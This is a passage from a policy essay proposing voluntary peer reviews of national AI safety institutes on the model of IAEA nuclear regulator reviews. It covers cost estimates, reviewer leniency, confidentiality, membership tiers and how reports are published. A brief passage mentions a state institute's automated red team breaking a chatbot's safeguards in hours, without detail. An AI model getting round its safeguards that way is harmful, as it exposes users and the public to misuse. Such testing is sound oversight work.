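The estimate for the self-assessment is the least certain. If the self-assessment took three times as long as estimated, the host's total would rise to 225 days, which is 1% of the large institute's year and 8.5% of the small one's. The share would also be higher during the busiest months. If the small institute did its self-assessment and the repeated evaluation in the same two months, the two tasks would take 70 of its 480 working days in that period, or about 15%.

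A review would cost roughly $330,000 before computing costs, based on IFP's costing of the American centre. IFP estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, or $1,600 per working day. At that rate, the host's time would cost about $167,000 and the reviewers' time $135,000. Seven return trips at an assumed $4,000 each would add $28,000. The total is around 3% of the American centre's annual budget and 0.4% of the British one. Salaries are lower in some other member countries, so a review would cost less there.

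If each of the ten members hosted a review every five years, the Network would run two a year. A small institute that supplied a tenth of the reviewers' time would spend an average of 38 days a year on hosting and reviewing, or 1.4% of its working time. In practice, the members with the most testing experience would have to supply more of the reviewers. Four members could do all the reviewing if each spent about 43 days a year on it, which would be a very small share of the British institute's working time.

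The estimate also leaves out the coordinator who would have to organise the reviews. The European Union has helped to pay for IRRS missions to its member states since 2011. According to the IAEA, the second phase of that funding, from 2016 to 2020, also supported courses for reviewers, reports analysing the findings and a shorter questionnaire. The Network would need a similar sponsor. Britain is the obvious candidate because it already coordinates the Network and has the largest known budget, but the other members might not want the best-funded institute to run the reviews as well.

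### What an institute could gain

#### Self-knowledge

The benefit of a self-assessment probably depends on the institute's size. In a large institute, two teams may use different rules for deciding when to stop improving a prompt without knowing it. A staff of 12 would notice this sooner. A small institute's more likely weakness is that only one person can run the cyber tests, a problem the staff already know about but haven't had time to fix. Writing down what would happen if that person left would at least bring the problem to the managers' attention.

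A small institute would find it harder to do the self-assessment well. In an institute of 12 people, the staff who analyse the answers would be judging close colleagues, and might have helped to write the answers. Borrowing an analyst from another institute for a week would solve this more cheaply than a larger visiting team.

A peer review could take less work if it followed INESIA's advice for evaluators with limited resources. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators who know which decision their work will inform should start with lightweight tests that quickly show whether there is any reason to look deeper. They should also state the limits of the work in their report.

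Organisers of a peer review could follow the same order. Before anyone travels, the host and one partner could exchange the logs of a single evaluation and spend two or three days trying to reproduce the result. If they succeeded, the visitors could skip that kind of test and spend their week on something else. This wouldn't work for every subject. Reviewers can't tell from even good logs whether a minister's office changes reports, so they should ask about independence however well the first check goes.

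The French advice about decisions is also a good test of whether to hold a review at all. A review might help another institute decide whether to repeat the host's tests, or help the host decide whether to replace its marking software. If the host can't name a decision that the findings might change, it should skip the review and leave its engineers to their usual work.

#### Trained reviewers and better methods

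Reviewers take home what they learn, and the IAEA counts this among the benefits of its missions. The benefit could be larger in AI because experience is so unevenly spread among institutes. An engineer from a new institute could spend a week reading the logs of a much larger testing team and asking the team why it made its choices. The engineer would learn more this way than from the team's published papers, which usually leave out failed attempts.

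The pool of reviewers would be very small, though. The IAEA has trained about as many reviewers as Britain's institute has technical staff. Nobody on the first AI review teams would have taken part in such a review before.

Reviews also spread good practices from the host to other institutes. The IAEA keeps a public database of the ones its teams have identified. A similar collection for AI could include small things that rarely merit a paper, such as a checklist for approving an agent's internet access. It would help newer institutes most, and sharing an entry would take little effort once the reviewers had written it.

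#### Support for a bigger budget

An institute's director might welcome a foreign report confirming that the institute needs more staff, but nuclear experience suggests that such reports often don't bring more staff. According to the IAEA, regulators' staffing and competence were among the most frequent subjects of its review teams' advice between 2018 and 2022, but shortages often persisted.

Another recommendation for more money may add little. The American centre, for example, already has plenty of support for a larger budget. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House subcommittee in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the government's AI plan assigns to it, three times what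 the administration has requested.

The administration wants to give the centre $17 million more while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by about $115 million, according to Gates and Szakal's figures. A foreign team could describe what the centre is unable to test, but Congress would still have to decide which programmes should lose money to pay for it. Britain's institute got its extra £120 million without any peer review.

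A review might have more influence in a country where few people understand the institute's work. A finance ministry unfamiliar with elicitation may take notice if five foreign specialists report that one engineer is doing three jobs. The recommendation should name the missing post and explain which tests the institute can't run without it.

### What an institute could lose

#### The wrong people at the wrong time

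The staff best able to answer reviewers' questions are usually the ones the institute most needs for testing, and they are hard to replace. The New York Times reports that Britain's institute pays up to £145,000 a year outside its senior leadership, and that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want the institute to take on new work, call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

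The American centre has even less capacity to spare. NIST, its parent agency, had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Those three would be a quarter of the staff if the centre still had only a dozen. If the centre had begun a self-assessment that month, the move would have taken away some of the people who knew the most.

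The timing of a review matters more for an AI institute than for a nuclear regulator. Britain's institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April. A review that week could have delayed work that security experts were waiting for. Nuclear regulators schedule their review missions far in advance, but an AI institute rarely knows two years ahead when a developer will offer it a new model. The host should be able to postpone a visit at a few days' notice, even though this would annoy the reviewers and waste some air fares.

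#### Paperwork

An institute that expects a review may write procedures to impress the reviewers. A new 40-page manual on elicitation would look good in a review but might not change how engineers test. Staff would also have to spend time updating it every year after the review.

Language models make this temptation stronger. Staff could have one draft the whole self-assessment in an afternoon, and the result would probably read well. That would save the host most of the 60 days in the estimate, but it would lose most of the benefit, which comes from staff arguing over what they actually do. Translation is a better use for the models. IRRS missions work in English, and if reviews of AI safety institutes did too, the Japanese, Korean and French institutes could machine-translate most of their documents and have someone check the important passages.

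Organisers could limit the paperwork by capping the self-assessment at 20 pages and asking for existing records instead of new descriptions. If the host has no record of something, it should be able to say so without writing a policy just for the review.

#### Small institutes that copy large ones

British ministers are proud that other countries have created institutes "in UK AISI's image", as Lloyd put it in a written answer in March. Reviewers from Britain could easily treat their own institute as the standard. Its red team attacks chatbots with a custom algorithm that sends thousands of prompts, and recently broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. A small institute that took this as good practice might build its own red team and find the same faults a few weeks later.

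A small institute would often do better to test what nobody else can, such as a model's safeguards in its country's language. Reviewers should also adjust their expectations to an institute's budget. By IFP's figures, the American centre could run basic evaluations of the main risks on $26 million a year, but it would have to neglect many secondary tasks and would have limited time for international partners. With $84 million it could do everything on IFP's list. Reviewers who judged the $26 million centre by the tasks of the $84 million one would find many gaps that the staff already knew about.

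Reviewers should therefore judge the host by the tasks its government has given it and the money it has. They can still tell the government if the money doesn't match the tasks.

### Would exchanges or shared tools give more?

The illustrative review uses 190 person-days in all. In the same time, two institutes could each send the other an engineer for 19 weeks. Both engineers would keep doing useful work, so neither institute would lose much capacity. Each institute would also learn far more about the other than a visitor could in five days. The main obstacle is secrecy. An institute may let a foreign reviewer see some of its procedures for a week but refuse to let a foreign engineer handle an unreleased model for four months.

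Shared tools could help more institutes at once than a review would. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. The British institute also released its Engineering Playbook in 2026. If engineers spent 190 days improving how Inspect records failed runs, every institute that uses it would benefit, whereas a review would mostly benefit one host and five reviewers.

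The savings could be large, because tests are expensive to build. IFP's $84 million budget includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. IFP expects many of the tests to last for years before they need major changes, which seems optimistic when the best models so often become too capable for them. If tests need replacing sooner, institutes have even more reason to share the cost. But they would also share any mistakes, as the joint exercises showed.

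An institute that wants only to increase its capacity should choose the exchange or the tools, but neither would give a minister or another government an independent opinion of its work. An engineer on exchange depends on the host's goodwill for four months and has little reason to write a critical report. An institute can also use excellent software badly, so having the tools would not show that its work is good.

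A small institute could also get help fixing the problems the team found by asking two of the five reviewers to stay for another two weeks. This would add 20 person-days to the cost. The team should finish its report before the repairs begin, and different people should carry out the follow-up review, so that the two who stayed don't judge their own work.

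## Would governments accept such reviews, and would reviewers be frank?

Most of the Network's governments could probably accept a voluntary review of their own institute, as long as they controlled what the visitors saw and what the public read. Unfortunately, a government could use the same controls to hide a bad result. Reviewers also have reasons to be gentle, because in a group of ten they can expect their hosts to review them before long. Nuclear regulators faced both problems, and took more than 20 years to get from a cool reception to a legal duty in the European Union. (Outside checks on AI companies are a different question, since they need a company's consent or a law.)

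### How peer pressure is supposed to work

In *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997), Monica Washington argued that peer pressure and public scrutiny can lead countries to follow nuclear safety standards that nobody can enforce. The model comes from science, where a researcher who presents bad data loses the respect of colleagues, and later perhaps a promotion or a grant.

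The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, applies the same idea to states. Its members report on their own nuclear safety and question each other's reports at regular meetings. During the negotiations, countries with few or no nuclear plants mostly wanted the IAEA to impose controls, while those with large programmes preferred incentives. The compromise was based on the belief that enlightened self-interest would work better than outside control.

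The Chernobyl accident of 1986 gave governments a self-interested reason to care about each other's reactors and to let foreigners look at their own, because it turned people against nuclear power far from the Soviet Union. The Netherlands dropped its plans for two reactors, and Austria, Denmark and Ireland renounced nuclear power entirely. The IAEA carried out 13 reviews of operating safety at power plants between 1983 and 1986, and ten in 1987 alone.

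Regulators were slower to accept peer review. A 1988 proposal for peer reviews of regulators was received coolly, by Washington's account, but the IAEA started a forerunner of the IRRS the next year. It offered the service to both industrialised and developing countries, which probably helped, because inviting a review didn't mark a country as backward.

The AI institutes have the conditions for peer pressure that this theory requires, but public scrutiny of them is much weaker. According to research that Washington cites, peer pressure works best in small groups that meet in person and stay together for a long time, and the Network is such a group. A badly run test in one country would probably not turn voters elsewhere against their own institute, so governments have less reason to volunteer for review than they had after Chernobyl.

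### Why colleagues go easy on each other

Washington also argues against relying on colleagues, who may overlook a problem because they sympathise with the people who have to solve it or hope for the same leniency when their turn comes. They may also tone down their public comments to protect the reputation of nuclear power. The closeness that makes peer pressure effective therefore also weakens it. Washington's remedy was for the Convention's members to reach hard conclusions and name names.

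Hosts had mixed motives too. Washington reported a suspicion that states ignored many recommendations because they mainly wanted a "clean bill of health". Later figures look better. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports that plant operators had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 95% of the issues by the follow-up, usually 18 months after the review. But the rate would also be high if lenient reviewers asked only for things the host was happy to do.

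Nuclear reviewers have sometimes been blunt. Some teams reviewing plants advised that continuing to run a reactor without improvements would be imprudent. The 2024 team in Britain kept its finding on radiation inspectors open despite the agency's efforts to recruit. But the 2007 team in Tokyo accepted a regulator inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power. Reviewers seem to find it easier to criticise a reactor or a staffing plan than how the host government is organised.

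AI institutes would find it hard to avoid trading favours, because some would have to review each other. Suppose that each of the ten institutes hosts one review every five years, with five reviewers from five other institutes. That makes 50 assignments in a cycle, but ten institutes form only 45 pairs, so in at least five pairs each institute would have to review the other. If the organisers picked teams at random, this would happen in about 14 pairs.

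If each team had four reviewers from the Network and one outsider, perhaps from a university or a measurement laboratory, no institute would have to review one of its own reviewers. The organisers could place the ten institutes in a circle and have each review the next four. This would remove the most obvious motive for leniency with almost no extra effort, but only if all ten institutes could supply competent reviewers. If the four most experienced members did all the reviewing, they would repeatedly review each other.

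### How the EU turned an invitation into a duty

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009) notes that member states had until then invited IAEA reviews voluntarily. It describes such reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and calls for peers to advise rather than judge. The Council's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) contains the current wording of the duty to invite reviews. At least once every ten years, each country must assess its own regulator and legal framework and invite an international peer review. It must report the outcome to the other member states and the European Commission.

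The 2014 directive added two kinds of review. At least every six years, member states examine each other's nuclear installations on a chosen topic and publish reports. After an accident that requires protective measures outside the site, the country concerned must invite an international review "without undue delay".

The law doesn't say who should carry out the ten-yearly review, but NucNet describes the IRRS as the "preferred choice" of EU countries.

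The law guarantees that a team will come, but a country need only invite it to review "relevant segments" of its system, and according to the 2009 directive, the country should be free to choose them. A reluctant government could therefore meet its obligation by showing visitors something it does well.

The Network can't copy this, because it has no power to make law for its members. It also lacks the practice of voluntary reviews that the EU could build on in 2009. Its members could still each promise to host one review within five years.

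They could also borrow the rule about accidents. An institute whose test harmed an outsider would invite colleagues from other institutes to examine what went wrong, perhaps within three months. Ministers might accept this more easily than a routine review because they would face questions about the accident anyway.

### What could reviewers see?

Governments have good reasons to keep some of an institute's work secret. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the Network. They would first ask whether the information could build trust, agreement or capacity. They would then ask whether it might belong to a company, and whether a leak could help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems.

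In the table, the groups and examples are Thurnherr's. The last column applies them to a peer review.

| Group | Examples | Use in a review |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of incidents | Judging management, staffing and written procedures |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, test results shared after a model's release | Judging elicitation and reproducing a score |
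| "High trust": do not share with the whole Network by default | Unreleased models, results shared before release, company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Rarely needed |

Reviewers could do much of their work with the low-risk material, but the elicitation records, which matter most, are in the gray area. Thurnherr warns that elicitation methods could help attackers bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Companies might also withhold information from an institute that shared it too widely. Adan and colleagues suggest keeping methods for national security tests among countries that already share intelligence. CSIS points out that the law may in some cases forbid an institute to share any information about models.

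The Canadian institute is more willing to share with other institutes. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), argues for selective disclosure and distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies and the developer. It counts the Network's members among the trusted bodies and would let evaluators send them, over a secure channel, even the methods that broke a model's safeguards. Dangerous test questions could go to vetted people who need them for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else would learn how the evaluators made and validated the questions, and might see some invented examples.

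A review team could work the same way. Most reviewers would read the validation records and a few invented questions, which should be enough to spot a poorly designed test. But they couldn't tell whether the real answer key was full of mistakes. One or two reviewers with security clearance, probably from close allies, could check a sample of the real questions and answers and tell the rest of the team whether the answers were sound.

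The review team could do most of its technical work on evaluations of models that are already public. If reviewers needed to see work on an unreleased model, the institute could ask the developer's permission when it negotiated access to the model. A developer would probably agree more readily to two named reviewers than to "the Network".

Governments already accept foreign reviews of their nuclear security. The IAEA runs a separate peer review service for this, IPPAS, which advises on protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. The IAEA lists a mission to the United States. A country that accepts such reviews could also let foreigners examine how its AI safety institute runs cyber tests, although it would want to choose the reviewers carefully.

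### Divided loyalties and the missing secretariat

In February 2026 NIST announced that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The EU AI Office might therefore suspect an American reviewer of defending American companies.

The best reply is that IRRS reviews work well enough even though every reviewer also works for a government. Americans and Russians have reviewed China's nuclear regulator together. A reviewer who must cite a written standard for each finding has little room to push a national interest. NIST also says the centre wants international methods to reflect "gold-standard measurement science", and a good reviewer would want the same.

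That reply works for test methods but is weaker for enforcement, since the AI Office can fine American companies. American reviewers could examine how the office scores a test and stay out of discussions about penalties. ISED wants evaluators to disclose any relationship with a model's developer. Reviewers from all countries could do the same, and also disclose relevant instructions from their governments.

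The United States would have its own reasons to take part. CSIS argued in 2024 that a seat beside the AI Office was valuable because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies. A place on a review team would let American engineers see first-hand how the Office tests their country's models. Persuading the United States to let foreigners into its own centre would be harder, but the NRC accepted an IRRS mission in 2010 and was preparing for another in 2024.

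The IAEA chooses the reviewers for the IRRS, but the Network has only a coordinating member, Britain, so the British institute would help choose its own reviewers.

Adan and colleagues prefer a small secretariat with permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating seats for others. This may work for organising meetings, but it suits peer reviews poorly because the two strongest members would always help run everyone else's reviews. They also mention a rotating secretariat, or one based in a single institute, the OECD or the UN.

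The OECD looks like the best of these for peer reviews because it already runs many and does not test AI models for a government. But Kenya and Singapore are not OECD members and would need an equal say.

The IAEA isn't perfectly neutral. It promotes nuclear energy as well as safety, and Washington asked whether it could do both. When the agency had its own radiation safety regulator reviewed in 2024, its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency was "leading by example", according to the IAEA. World Nuclear News reported that the review team told the agency to check whether the regulator had enough money and staff.

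Britain could set a similar example by hosting the Network's first review and letting another member choose the team. This would be quicker than waiting for a secretariat, and other governments would find it harder to say that reviews were only for weaker institutes.

### Unequal members

CSIS and Adan and colleagues both want the Network to treat its members differently according to what they can contribute. CSIS would give more influence to those that invest more, and would require newcomers to show some expertise. Adan and colleagues propose three tiers:

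- Core members would have an established institute. They could vote, lead working groups and use everything the Network shares.
- Associate members would be countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning. They could join working groups and use some of the shared material, but could not vote.
- Observers, such as companies, universities and other governments, would join particular projects.

Dividing members into core and associate tiers would make it easier to protect secrets, because core members would need strong cybersecurity. It would also make one-way reviews more likely, with core members reviewing associates but never being reviewed by them. Associates would then have good reason to tell core members what they wanted to hear, because core members decide what associates may see.

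A new institute may be unable to judge an experienced one in some subjects, which is an argument for one-way reviews, but it may be the better judge in others. A Kenyan reviewer may know better than a British one whether an automatic judge works well in Swahili, and a reviewer from any institute can ask why a minister's office saw a draft. A sensible rule would be to match reviewers to tasks and have every member both host reviews and supply reviewers.

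A 1996 plan for the nuclear treaty's meetings offers a useful precedent. It would put each of the five countries with the most reactors in a different group, alongside countries with fewer. The United States had 109 reactors at the time, while some members of its group might have had one or two. Countries with few reactors would therefore question those with many, and the countries with the most could not form a group of their own.

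### China's absence

Network members would learn little about Chinese testing from these reviews, because China isn't a member. Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that China could become an associate, or that particular Chinese organisations could join as observers. They named the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used platform for evaluating models, and CAICT, a government think tank that also runs evaluations. Britain similarly invited Chinese officials to some, but not all, of the meetings at its 2023 AI summit.

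China has hosted a full nuclear review, so it doesn't object to foreign reviewers in principle. The bigger obstacle is the Network's existing members. In 2024, according to CSIS, the Network worked by consensus or by letting members opt in, so the United States could probably have blocked China's entry. The US centre's work against adversary systems makes the United States even less likely to welcome China now, as does the divide described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

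The members could still publish their questionnaire and review standard. Chinese evaluators could then use them to assess themselves, and could test the same public model as foreign colleagues and compare results. Other governments would have little reason to trust a self-assessment on its own, but a joint test would give them results they could check.

### What if the government changes the institute's aims?

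The American and British institutes both received new priorities in 2025. An IRRS follow-up usually comes years after the original mission. On that schedule, a review team returning to either institute could have found that some of its advice no longer applied.

Suppose reviewers had visited the British institute in autumn 2024 and recommended better tests for biased outputs. At a follow-up in autumn 2026, they would have found that the government had moved this work elsewhere. The reviewers should give the recommendation a separate label, such as "withdrawn after a change of aims", and record who now does the work, because calling it a failure would be unfair and counting it as closed would be misleading.

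It is harder to decide whether the team should criticise the change itself. Nuclear reviewers can criticise a government because there are agreed standards for how it must treat its regulator. The 2014 EU directive requires a regulator to be functionally separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, and to be able to release safety information without another body's clearance unless this endangers interests such as security. No comparable standard lists the risks that an AI institute must test for. Reviewers who told an elected government to bring back tests for bias would be giving a political opinion, and the government probably wouldn't welcome them again.

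But if reviewers judge only how well an institute does its tasks, a government could guarantee a good review by cutting those tasks. The team should therefore report the effects of the change: which tests stopped, whether anyone else took them over, whether other institutes had relied on them, and whether the money and staff fit the new tasks. It can do this without saying that the old aims were better.

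Reviewers should judge one part of the mandate directly: whether a minister can alter or suppress a result. If a minister can, nobody can rely on what the institute publishes, whatever risks it studies. Reviewers could use the policy discussion to raise disagreements that are more political. The IAEA allows legal and organisational topics in its policy discussions and can propose some itself.

A follow-up after one year, as in the illustrative review, would leave less time for a reorganisation before it. The team could also address each finding to whoever is responsible for the relevant task, so that the finding still applies if the institute no longer exists.

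### Who should read the report?

Publishing reviews puts pressure on the host but may make it less willing to invite reviewers. Washington noted this risk in 1997, when the IAEA had begun collecting its plant review results in a database. A plant with a poor record might work harder to improve it, or might stop asking for reviews. The nuclear system now has examples of several approaches to publication.

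| Choice | Nuclear example | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the report | Lithuania's 2026 IRRS mission | The public can hold the government to the advice | Hosts narrow the scope, and reviewers soften their wording |
| Share the outcome with other governments | The EU's ten-yearly reviews | Those who rely on the host learn of its faults | The public may hear only the good news |
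| Keep the report private | The IAEA lists no report for the security missions to the United States and Senegal | Reviewers can describe weaknesses in detail | The host can ignore them |

The missing security reports are only suggestive, because the IAEA's list also lacks reports for some non-security missions. But every IRRS mission listed near the two security missions has a downloadable report, so reviews of regulators seem to be more open than security reviews.

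An AI institute should publish part of the report and share the rest, roughly as the Canadian institute proposes for test results. The public would get the scope, the findings and the host's reply. Network members would also get the technical evidence, so they could decide whether to rely on the host's tests. Only the host and cleared reviewers would see details that could help an attacker or expose a company's secrets.

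The host should agree to these terms before the visit, while nobody knows what the team will find. It should also commit to a publication date and a follow-up. Washington relays a tougher suggestion, that the IAEA refuse to start a review until the state agrees to let the team return and check its progress.

If the host later withholds a finding, the public version should at least state that it exists and what it concerns. A government that won't accept even this probably wants a certificate more than advice, and the other institutes would do better not to send their engineers.
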